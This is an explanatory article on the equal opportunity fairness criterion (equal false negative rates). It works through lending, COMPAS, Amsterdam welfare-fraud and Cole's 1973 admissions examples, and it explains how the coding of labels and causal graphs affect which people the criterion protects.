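# Equal Opportunity and False Negative Error Rate Balance: The Moral Case and the Causal Link to Equalized Odds

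## What equal opportunity requires of a decision rule

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for decisions based on predictions, such as whether to grant a loan, admit a student or hire an applicant. Among people who merit the favourable decision, the share who are refused must be the same in every group. The groups are usually ones that anti-discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes.

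Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the criterion equal opportunity and gave it its modern form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls the same criterion false negative error rate balance, and *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls it false negative parity. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) treats equal false negative rates as the standard setup for fairness between groups.

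### A lender and two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 800 applicants would repay a loan and 200 would default. The lender approves 720 of the repayers and 60 of the defaulters. In group 2, 500 applicants would repay and 500 would default. The lender approves 350 of the repayers and 100 of the defaulters. The example includes whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

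Some notation keeps the definitions short. The outcome label Y records what the data show about a person, and here Y=1 marks someone who would repay. People with Y=1 are the positives and people with Y=0 are the negatives, although some authors assign the labels the other way round. A label class is everyone with the same label. The decision is D, with D=1 for approval, and A stands for the group. P(D=0 | Y=1, A=2) then means the share of refusals among group 2's repayers. The quantities that matter are:

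- the base rate, P(Y=1 | A), which is the share of a group who are positives. It is 80% in group 1 and 50% in group 2;
- the false negative rate, P(D=0 | Y=1, A), which is the share of positives whom the lender refuses. It is 80 out of 800, or 10%, in group 1 and 150 out of 500, or 30%, in group 2;
- the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate: 90% and 70%;
- the false positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=0, A), which is the share of negatives whom the lender approves. It is 60 out of 200, or 30%, in group 1 and 100 out of 500, or 20%, in group 2.

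A group's false negative rate is the share of its repayers whom the lender refuses. Refused repayers make up 8% of all applicants in group 1 and 15% in group 2, but these percentages are not false negative rates, because they also depend on the proportion of applicants in each group who are repayers.

Equal opportunity requires P(D=0 | Y=1, A=1) = P(D=0 | Y=1, A=2). The lender fails this requirement because a repayer in group 2 is three times as likely to be refused as a repayer in group 1. Equalized odds requires both equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, and the lender meets neither requirement.

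Now suppose the lender lowers its standard for group 2 and approves 450 of the repayers and 225 of the defaulters. It makes 225 more loans than before, 100 to people who will repay and 125 to people who will default.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, original cutoff | Group 2, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 720 of 800 | 350 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Defaulters approved | 60 of 200 | 100 of 500 | 225 of 500 |
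| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 45% | 67.5% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92.3% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Equal opportunity now holds because the true positive rate is 90% in both groups. Equalized odds still fails because the false positive rate is 30% in group 1 and 45% in group 2. This gap is wider than before, and group 2 now has the higher rate. Equal opportunity places no limit on the false positive rate, so a lender can satisfy it while approving defaulters at very different rates in the two groups.

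Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, checked a classifier for real German loan applicants against a list of fairness criteria. It met false negative error rate balance but failed both false positive error rate balance and equalized odds.

The criterion requires both groups to have the same false negative rate but does not limit how high that rate is. The lender could have met it by raising its standard for group 1 until it approved only 70% of that group's repayers. It could also have refused everybody, which gives a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. A lender that predicted perfectly would meet the criterion with no false negatives. Hardt and colleagues consider this a merit of their definition, because it never conflicts with accurate prediction.

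### Demographic parity and predictive parity

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, regardless of the labels. The lender fails it both before the change, when the approval rates are 78% and 45%, and after it, when they are 78% and 67.5%. Even a lender that made no errors would fail it here, because it would approve 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2.

Google's *Fairness*, a page from an online course, gives an admissions example that satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. A college admits 14 of 35 qualified candidates from the majority group and 6 of 15 from the minority group, and admits nobody unqualified. Qualified candidates in both groups have a 40% chance of admission, so equal opportunity holds. The majority group has 80 candidates in all and the minority group has 20, so the overall admission rates are 17.5% and 30%, and demographic parity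 fails.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) give one reason to still prefer demographic parity in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions. If the labels are measured with more error for one group than for another, that error affects any criterion that depends on the labels.

Predictive parity requires the share of positives among people who receive the favourable decision to be the same in every group. For the lender, this means approved applicants should repay at the same rate in each group, but 92.3% repay in group 1 and 77.8% in group 2. The change that secured equal opportunity lowers the group 2 figure to 66.7%, which widens the gap from about 15 percentage points to about 26.

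Equal opportunity groups people by what they would in fact do and compares their chances of approval, while predictive parity groups them by the decision they receive and compares what happens afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues associate equal opportunity with the perspective of the people being assessed, and predictive parity with that of the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome.

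The arithmetic that ties them together is short. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, writes it as:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positives among people with a favourable decision. The false positive rate is 4 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 30% for group 1 and 1 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 45% for group 2 after the change.

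Suppose the lender could give group 2 the same false negative rate and the same repayment rate among approved applicants as group 1. The formula then gives group 2 a false positive rate of 1 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 7.5%, against 30% in group 1. Equal opportunity and predictive parity are therefore compatible in principle, but only if the false positive rates differ by a factor of four, which is the ratio between the two groups' odds of repaying. It follows, as Chouldechova showed, that when base rates differ, a rule that satisfies predictive parity cannot also equalize both false positive and false negative rates across the groups, unless it produces no false positives, as in Google's admissions example.

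### Scores, cutoffs and ROC curves

Lenders usually compute a score that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, then approve everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Mitchell and colleagues give two conditions under which a single cutoff for everyone serves the decision-maker best. The score must be a good estimate of the true probability of repayment, and the harm to the decision-maker from each kind of mistake must be the same for every applicant.

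Calibration applies to the score itself and requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Some authors use a stricter version, in which 70% of the people with a score of 70% must also be positives.

A calibrated score with one cutoff for everyone can still produce the lender's original figures. Suppose the cutoff is 70%, and every approved applicant scores either 70% or 95%. In group 1, 696 approved applicants score 95% and 84 score 70%. In group 2, 140 score 95% and 310 score 70%. If the scores are accurate, 720 approved applicants repay in group 1 and 350 in group 2, as before. A score of 95% means the same thing in both groups, but far more of group 1's approved applicants score 95%. This is why a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, as Chouldechova explains, and the score in this example also fails equal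 opportunity.

Moving the cutoff changes both error rates, because a lower cutoff lets in more repayers and more defaulters. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of rates that a score can produce, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cutoff is so high that the lender approves nobody, and ends at the top right, where the lender approves everybody. If a score separates repayers from defaulters well, its curve bulges towards the top left.

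Each group has its own curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Group 2's curve passes through a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70% at the original cutoff, and through 45% and 90% at the lower one. Group 1's curve passes through 30% and 90%. Equal opportunity requires the lender to choose points at the same height on the two curves, while equalized odds requires the same point for both groups.

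Hardt and colleagues show that the lender can always achieve equal opportunity with one fixed cutoff per group, provided the curves have no gaps. Equalized odds is harder because the curves may meet only at their two ends, in which case the lender has to randomize. Suppose it applies the original cutoff to 60% of group 2's applicants, chosen at random, and the lower cutoff to the other 40%. The false positive rate becomes 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% = 30%, which matches group 1's, but the true positive rate becomes 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%, which differs from group 1's.

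If no intermediate cutoff does better, the lender can reach equalized odds at that false positive rate only by making worse decisions about group 1. One way is to apply the normal cutoff to 80% of group 1's applicants, chosen at random, approve another 6% regardless of their scores, and refuse the remaining 14%. Group 1 then matches group 2, with a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 78%. The lender now refuses 176 of group 1's repayers, up from 80, and nobody in group 2 benefits from the extra refusals.

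Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways the groups' curves can coincide. They call the curves identical if each cutoff gives the same pair of rates in every group, in which case any common cutoff satisfies equalized odds. They call the curves matching if the groups trace out the same line but reach a given point at different cutoffs. The lender can then still satisfy equalized odds without randomizing, but it needs a separate cutoff for each group.

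Hardt and colleagues also tried the criteria on credit data: 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, with race as the protected characteristic. They counted people as defaulters if they had left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender made money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared its profit under each rule with the most it could earn with no fairness constraint:

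- a single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3%;
- equal opportunity earned 92.8%;
- equalized odds earned 80.2%;
- demographic parity earned 69.8%.

Among people who would not default, black people found it much harder to qualify under the single cutoff than white or Asian people did. The estimated costs of the fairer rules are based on one score and one assumed ratio of gains to losses, so they do not apply to other lenders. The estimates may also be too high because, as the textbook chapter *Classification* warns, an analyst who has only aggregate figures can move the cutoffs but cannot retrain the score with a fairness criterion in mind.

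### Causal graphs, blocked paths and colliders

Every measure so far comes from counting people by group, label, and score or decision. These counts do not show how a difference arose. A gap in approval rates might come from a loan officer who dislikes one group, or from social inequality that existed long before anyone applied. Telling these apart requires causal assumptions, and a causal graph is a way to write them down.

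In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to each variable it directly affects. A missing arrow is also an assumption, namely that there is no direct effect. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for medical researchers, that data alone cannot prove these assumptions.

*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, an article on genetic studies, gives an example in which ear infections and throat infections both send people to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The graph is ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection.

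A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. An open path can carry an association between the variables at its ends, and a closed path cannot. To condition on a variable means to compare only people who have the same value of it, for instance only people who went to the clinic. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, set out what conditioning does to a path, and the answer depends on how the arrows meet:

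- In a chain, one thing leads to the next. Suppose ear infections bring people to the clinic only by giving them earache: ear infection → earache → clinic visit. The path is open. Among people who all have earache, however, knowing who has an infection no longer helps to predict who visits. Conditioning on earache blocks the path.
- With a common cause, the arrows point outwards. Suppose a cold made both infections more likely: ear infection ← cold → throat infection. The infections would then tend to occur together. Among people who all have a cold they would be unrelated, so conditioning on the cold blocks the path.
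- With a common effect, the arrows point inwards, as they do at the clinic visit. Such a variable is a collider. The path is closed to begin with, and conditioning on the collider opens it.

An invented example illustrates the collider. Suppose that out of 10,000 people, 10% have an ear infection and 10% have a throat infection, independently, so that 100 people have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic, and nobody else does. In the whole population, the chance of a throat infection is 10% whether or not a person has an ear infection. The clinic sees 1,900 patients. Of the 1,000 with an ear infection, 100, or 10%, also have a throat infection. All 900 without an ear infection have a throat infection, because otherwise they would not have come. Among patients, then, not having one infection guarantees having the other, even though neither infection affects the other.

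Conditioning on a consequence of the collider, such as a prescription from the clinic, also opens the path. If conditioning leaves no open path between two variables, they are independent among the people who remain. Two variables can also be independent when paths between them are open, because the effects along two open paths can cancel out.

Equal opportunity requires the decision to be independent of group among people with Y=1, and equalized odds requires this among people with Y=0 as well. Suppose the lender's causal graph is group → label → score → decision, where the label Y is 1 for reliable borrowers and reliability affects the score through credit history. Conditioning on the label blocks the only path from group to decision, so both error rates are equal across groups. If group also affects the score by another route, such as the neighbourhood where a person lives, that path stays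 open after conditioning and the error rates will generally differ.

Selection determines who appears in the data, and it amounts to conditioning that nobody chose. Greenland and Pearl point out that researchers can only examine associations among the people in the study. If several causes affect who gets in, selection can create or change associations between them.

Lenders observe repayment only for people to whom they gave a loan, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call selective labels. Suppose past approvals depended on applicants' income and on the impression they made on a loan officer, and that the two were unrelated among applicants. Approval is then a collider. Borrowers with low incomes will mostly have made a good impression, because low-income applicants who made a poor one were usually rejected. If the officers also held group 2 to a higher standard, group 2 borrowers will be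 more reliable than group 2 applicants in general. A false negative rate computed from these records applies to past borrowers and may be quite wrong for future applicants.

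## Which people count as positives, and which error is the false negative

Which of the lender's errors count as false negatives depends on the notation. Here, Y=1 means that an applicant would repay and D=1 means approval, so a refused repayer is a false negative. If Y=1 instead meant default and D=1 meant refusal, a refused repayer would be a false positive and an approved defaulter would be a false negative, even though the lender's decisions would be the same.

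Hardt and colleagues use Y=1 for what they call the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, but their introduction gives "default on loan" as an example of an outcome to predict. Most risk assessment tools use Y=1 for the bad outcome, such as a new crime, a disease or a fraudulent claim, because that is what their makers want to find.

The choice of positive class matters for equal opportunity because the criterion covers only people with Y=1, so reversing the labels changes whom it protects. Reversing them doesn't affect whether equalized odds holds, because that criterion covers both classes. It doesn't affect demographic parity either, since groups with equal approval rates also have equal refusal rates.

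### COMPAS with reoffending as the positive outcome

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives them scores from 1 to 10. Race is not an input. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

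ProPublica, an American news organisation, published the best-known analysis of the tool, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, in May 2016. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial ones, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and higher scores as higher risk.

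The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants in the usual coding, where Y=1 means the defendant reoffended and D=1 means the defendant was rated higher-risk.

| Y=1: reoffended | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
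| Reoffended, rated higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica's main complaint was about the false positive rate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Those ratings included medium scores, but the gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10. Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to receive such a score.

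Someone who applied equal opportunity to this table without checking the coding would compare the false negative rates instead. The criterion fails on those rates too, but white defendants have the higher one. The analyst would conclude that COMPAS treated white defendants unfairly by rating too many white reoffenders as low risk, even though a low-risk rating benefits the defendant.

### The same defendants with the labels reversed

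Now let Y=1 mean that the defendant did not reoffend and D=1 mean a low-risk rating, which is the rating a defendant hopes for.

| Y=1: did not reoffend | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk (true positives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk (false negatives) | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk (false positives) | 532 | 461 |
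| Reoffended, rated higher risk (true negatives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negative rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False positive rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of low-risk defendants who did not reoffend | 65.0% | 71.2% |

The counts are identical, but ProPublica's complaint is now that COMPAS violates equal opportunity. The false negative rate is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

Predictive parity also depends on the coding. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, recounts the defence by COMPAS's makers that Black defendants rated high-risk were no less likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same rating. In the first table, which compares defendants rated high-risk, the share who reoffended is about 4 points higher for Black defendants. In the second table, which compares defendants rated low-risk, the share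 who did not reoffend is about 6 points higher for white defendants.

The last row of each table is less reliable than the error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. Correcting it lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. Each of those rates is calculated within one label class, so extra people in the other class don't affect it. Figures that mix the two classes, such as the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, do change.

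Every row is also limited because, as Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning*, a philosophical paper on error rates, COMPAS has access only to data on new arrests, not new crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some Black defendants counted as reoffending did nothing that would have gotten a white defendant arrested.

### Reading papers that use different codings

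*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) illustrates the case for equal opportunity with a court, where a false negative "represents an innocent person (Y=1) who is found guilty ..." and f(X) is the decision. Since Y=1 means innocence and f(X)=1 means acquittal, the example follows Hardt and colleagues' coding and appeals to the presumption of innocence.

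The same paper's running example uses the opposite coding. There Y records a reported and prosecuted crime, so a false negative is an offender whom the model predicts to be harmless. The courtroom remark is sound, but a reader who applied it to recidivism data coded this way without first reversing the labels would protect the wrong people.

McNamara codes reoffending as 1 and calls equal false positive rates among non-reoffenders "equality of opportunity", citing Hardt and colleagues. Taken literally, their definition requires equal true positive rates, which under this coding would be rates among reoffenders. But McNamara still identifies the people the definition protects, because non-reoffenders are the ones with a claim to a low-risk rating. The University of Toronto lecture page *Fairness in Machine Learning* also treats "false-positive parity" and "equal opportunity" as two names for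 one criterion when it discusses COMPAS. That is correct for COMPAS but wrong for a lender that codes repayment as 1.

McNamara also trained a new model on ProPublica's data, using age, sex, race and criminal history. Among non-reoffenders, it predicted an average reoffending rate of 47.8% for African-Americans and 36.2% for everyone else. If non-reoffenders count as the positives, these are false negative rates. The gap is therefore not unique to COMPAS.

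The term "predictive equality", which means equal false positive rates, causes the same trouble. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, use it for bail decisions, with Y=1 for defendants who would commit a violent crime if released. Predictive equality then means that harmless defendants are detained at equal rates across groups. Verma and Rubin use it for credit, with Y=1 for good credit, so it compares how often people with bad credit receive good scores. Among married or divorced people with bad credit, their classifier gave a good score to 70% of the men and 55% of the women. A high false positive rate therefore harms defendants in the bail example, but in the credit example it gives people scores that their records do not support.

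### Who has a claim, and what refusal costs

Which people to code as positives depends on how the decision affects them. An analyst can work this out by asking who has a claim to the favourable decision and what they lose if refused. Those with a claim are the positives, and refusing one of them is a false negative.

| Decision | Favourable decision | People with a claim to it | Cost of refusal to them | Usual Y=1 in risk tools |
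|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | A loan | Applicants who would repay | Losing the loan | Default, so reverse it |
| Disease screening | Further examination or treatment | People who are ill | Delayed treatment | Disease, so keep it |
| Fraud inspection | No investigation | People whose applications are in order | An intrusive inquiry | Fraud or error, so reverse it |
| Bail | Release before trial | Defendants who would not reoffend | Detention | Reoffending, so reverse it |

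Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) reach a similar rule from the decision-maker's side in *Aequitas*. Their open-source toolkit for checking models for bias includes a "fairness tree" that they designed with policymakers. Under the tree, users should compare how often the model misses people who need the intervention if it helps people, and how often the model wrongly selects people if it hurts them. In the coding based on claims, both errors are false negatives, because in each case someone with a claim to better treatment did not get it.

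Who counts as a positive can depend on how a prediction is used. Saleiro and colleagues worked with a large American city that wanted to predict who would reoffend within six months and offer preventive help to the 150 people at highest risk, so people who would reoffend are the positives. COMPAS also predicts reoffending, but in Broward County a high score could lead to detention, so for bail decisions people who would reoffend are the negatives.

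Long imagines a version of COMPAS in which officials give cash to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. On ProPublica's figures, 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders would not get the cash, so white defendants would have the higher false negative rate. Long uses the case to argue against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, since equalizing them here would mean setting a higher threshold for Black people to receive the cash.

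This is a good objection to a rule that always protects people who are not rearrested. It is weaker against equal opportunity when positives are defined as the people with a claim to the cash, because here those are the people at risk. Part of the objection still applies, because equalizing the payment rate among reoffenders would require either a lower cutoff for white defendants or a higher one for Black defendants.

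The city's programme also shows that the right coding does not always make the false negative rate useful. About 400,000 people were in the pool, and choosing at random would have found a future reoffender 4.4% of the time, which implies roughly 17,600 future reoffenders. The model chose 150 people, of whom 73%, or about 110, were future reoffenders. More than 99% of the people with a claim therefore got no help, and with only 150 places the false negative rate was bound to be about that high in any large group. Saleiro and colleagues instead compared the share of future reoffenders among people the model did not choose, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. Because the model chose so few people, though, that share is almost the same as the group's base rate and depends very little on whom the model chose.

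### Fraud inspection in Amsterdam

A welfare model built by the city of Amsterdam shows what the coding means for an inspector. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model flagged applications as "investigation worthy". Flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

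Among applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation, the first version of the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch people and 25.9% of Dutch people. The newsroom calls these false positive rates because the model coded "investigation worthy" as 1. If the labels are reversed, so that applicants who did not warrant investigation count as positives, the same figures are false negative rates, and the model fails equal opportunity because they differ.

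The city chose instead to equalize the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. That share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. This gap is much smaller than the gap in error rates because only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had applications in order, against about 53% of Dutch ones. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. If the aim is to protect people with a claim to be left alone, the error rate is the better measure, because the city's share is taken over everyone in the group, including people who have no such claim.

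Lighthouse Reports notes that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training data came from past investigations, so case workers' biases may have affected which applicants appeared to have a claim. The city retrained the model to reduce the gap, but abandoned it after a 2023 pilot in which the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

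### When both label classes have something to lose

From here on, Y=1 means that a person has a claim to the favourable decision and D=1 means that they receive it, whichever coding a source uses. ProPublica's false positive rates therefore become false negative rates. This convention keeps the terms consistent, but it cannot settle which people should count as positives when a mistake can harm people in both label classes.

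Disease screening, unlike lending, has no single decision that everybody wants. An ill person benefits from being flagged, while a healthy person benefits from an all-clear, which can spare them needless tests. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that read chest X-rays. They counted a missed illness as a false negative when the label was a disease and as a false positive when the label was "no finding", and described equal rates of either error as an instance of equal opportunity.

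Yang and colleagues also measured the opposite error, declaring a healthy patient ill. Groups with a higher rate of missed illness tended to have a lower rate of false alarms. An audit of only one error would therefore overlook differences in the other, and the two errors would usually disadvantage different groups. Screening programmes need to compare both rates, and calling them "missed illness" and "false alarm" avoids confusion over which outcome is coded as positive.

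Bail raises two difficulties. One is that a mistaken release can harm victims of crime, who are outside the data and belong to neither label class. Corbett-Davies and colleagues include them by giving each prevented violent crime a benefit of 1 and each detention a harm of c, between 0 and 1. A court that wants the greatest net benefit detains a defendant when the probability of a violent crime is at least c. If c is 0.2, detaining five people does as much harm as one violent crime. Detention does the same harm whether or not the defendant would have offended, so detaining someone who would have committed a violent crime brings a net benefit of 1 − c, or 0.8 in this example, and detaining anyone else brings a net loss of c.

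The other difficulty is that defendants who would reoffend may also have a claim to release, since no court has yet convicted them of the offence they are charged with. If every defendant has that claim, everyone has Y=1. The false negative rate is then the share of each group that the court detains, and equal opportunity is the same as demographic parity. Whether to use the reoffending label therefore depends on what justifies detention, which cannot be determined from error rates.

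Lending has a milder version of the problem. When the lender in the earlier example lowered its cutoff for group 2, it made 125 more loans to people who would default. A default can leave a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record, so some of those borrowers would have been better off if the lender had refused them. Equal opportunity does not count this harm, even if the lender causes more of it in one group than in the other.

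Saleiro and colleagues also compared both kinds of mistake in a model that a police department used to pick officers for extra training or counselling before they harmed someone. The model's flags were more often wrong for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for African American officers. It was also slightly more likely to miss at-risk officers in these two groups. The department had reason to look at both errors, because a wrong flag affects the officer, while a missed one can also affect a member of the public.

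## From Cole's selection model of 1973 to Hardt's classifier

Researchers in educational testing had proposed the criterion that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016 more than forty years before them. The United States Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by universities that receive federal money and by employers with 15 or more staff. Many of these universities and employers used tests to choose applicants, and researchers began to ask how to tell whether a test was unfair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace this work from 1966 to 1976 and match its definitions of fairness to those used in machine learning.

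### Cole's rule for admissions and hiring

In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole compared six definitions of fair selection, including her own. The American College Testing Program first issued the paper as ACT Research Report 51, and it appeared in a journal in 1973.

Most colleges at the time followed what Cole calls the regression model. A college uses past students' records to estimate how test scores relate to later grades, separately for each group if the relationship differs. It then admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Under this model, a test is biased if it consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group.

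Robert Thorndike had proposed an alternative in 1971, in which each group's admission rate is proportional to its success rate. Under his rule, if 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the college would admit the two groups at rates in the ratio 50 to 80.

Cole thought that both rules could be unfair to the same people, namely applicants who would succeed if admitted. Two such applicants could have different chances of admission because they belonged to different groups. Her equal opportunity model requires those chances to be the same. If Y=1 marks an applicant who would reach a satisfactory standard and D=1 means admission, the rule is:

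P(D=1 | Y=1, A=1) = P(D=1 | Y=1, A=2)

This is the same equation as Hardt and colleagues' definition. Cole described the people it protects as "potentially successful" applicants. A college cannot identify them individually in advance, but if it knows how scores relate to performance in each group, it can calculate what share of them it would admit at a given cutoff.

### Case B: 500 applicants for 100 places

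In Case B of Cole's five hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 college places. Test scores and later performance are normally distributed in each group, with a correlation of 0.5. The minority's average test score is one standard deviation below the majority's. The regression lines are identical, so a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If the college admitted everyone, 50% of the majority and about 31% of the minority would succeed, which is 200 majority applicants and about 31 minority applicants.

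The college needs two cutoffs that fill exactly 100 places and give potentially successful applicants the same chance in each group. Cole found them by trial and error with printed tables of the normal distribution:

1. Choose a trial cutoff for the minority group.
2. Look up the share of all minority applicants who would both clear that cutoff and succeed, and divide it by the share who would succeed. The result is the chance of admission for a potentially successful minority applicant.
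3. Find the majority cutoff that gives potentially successful majority applicants the same chance.
4. Count how many people the two cutoffs admit. If the total is not 100, try another minority cutoff.

The search ends at −0.02 for the minority and 0.81 for the majority. The table compares this result with the other rules.

| Rule | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Minority admitted | Majority admitted | Chance for potentially successful minority applicants | Chance for potentially successful majority applicants |
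|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 10% | 37% |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% | 27% | 34% |
| Equal opportunity | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% | 32% | 32% |

Cole gives the 32% figures, and the other figures in the last two columns follow from the same bell curves. Of the 31 minority applicants who would succeed, the college admits about 3 under the single cutoff and about 10 under Cole's rule.

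The change lowers the college's success rate only slightly. About 76 of its 100 students succeed under the single cutoff and about 75 under Cole's rule. Across her five cases, the largest fall in the overall success rate was from 88% to 81%.

The rule has another drawback, which does not appear in the totals. A majority applicant who scores 0.5 is refused, while a minority applicant who scores 0.1 gets in, even though the regression line predicts better performance from the majority applicant. The success rates of admitted students also diverge, from about 74% for the minority and 76% for the majority under the single cutoff to 61% and 78% under Cole's rule. Anyone who thinks equal predictions should lead to equal treatment will regard this as unfair, and Thorndike had already warned that the two ideas of fairness would always conflict.

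The difference between the rules grows when the test predicts poorly for the minority. A weak test gives little information about individuals, so every minority applicant's predicted grade stays close to the group's average. If that average is below the standard for admission, hardly any of them are admitted. In Case D the regression model admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them would succeed. Under Cole's rule, a college with a weak test must instead admit more people from the group to reach the same share of those who would succeed. Cole argued that the college, rather than the applicant, should bear the consequences of a poor test.

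The rule does not favour minorities as such. When Cole swapped the two groups' data, the regression model became unfair to the majority by her definition, and her rule corrected that instead.

### Why the research stopped

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive rates together with equal true negative rates (equalized odds) and objected to criteria of this kind, including Cole's. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research into quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards.

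In *The New Faces of Fairness*, Cole and Zieky (2001) called the research on test fairness "ultimately disappointing". Researchers had not agreed on a method for deciding whether a test was fair, and no statistic could settle whether a single question was fair. They added that the profession and the public often disagreed about fairness.

Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute the failure to the number of competing definitions. Each had some appeal, but they gave different answers, and there was no mathematical basis for choosing between them. Robert Linn had pointed out in 1976 that the models contained implicit values, which researchers needed to address explicitly. Testing companies moved to a narrower problem they could solve, checking whether people of equal ability from different groups did equally well on each test question.

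The law also became more restrictive about separate standards. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking job applicants by percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. With these rankings, a single percentile cutoff selects the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Congress banned race-norming in 1991. Cole's rule equalizes a different quantity, but it also requires different test scores from different groups.

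### The 2016 definition

Hardt and colleagues arrived at the same equation from machine learning and cited none of the testing literature. They began with equalized odds and relaxed it by dropping the requirement for people with Y=0.

Every rule that satisfies equalized odds therefore satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse is not true. A lender that only has to satisfy equal opportunity has more rules to choose from, so its best result is at least as good as under equalized odds.

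Many pairs of cutoffs give equal true positive rates, and Cole's college picked the pair that filled its places. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper has no fixed number of loans to make. Instead, it assigns a cost to each kind of error and picks the pair with the lowest total cost.

Hardt and colleagues also gave a general method for meeting either criterion. It is called post-processing because it changes how the lender uses the scores without changing the trained model. The lender sets the cutoffs using past records of each person's score, group and label, and then needs only the score and group to decide about a new applicant. The method works even when a vendor keeps its model secret.

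### Finding the cutoffs for equal opportunity

The method for equal opportunity has four steps:

1. Use the past records to draw each group's ROC curve.
2. Choose a target true positive rate, and find the cutoff in each group that reaches it.
3. Add up the cost of the false positives and false negatives that these cutoffs produce.
4. Repeat for other targets and keep the cheapest.

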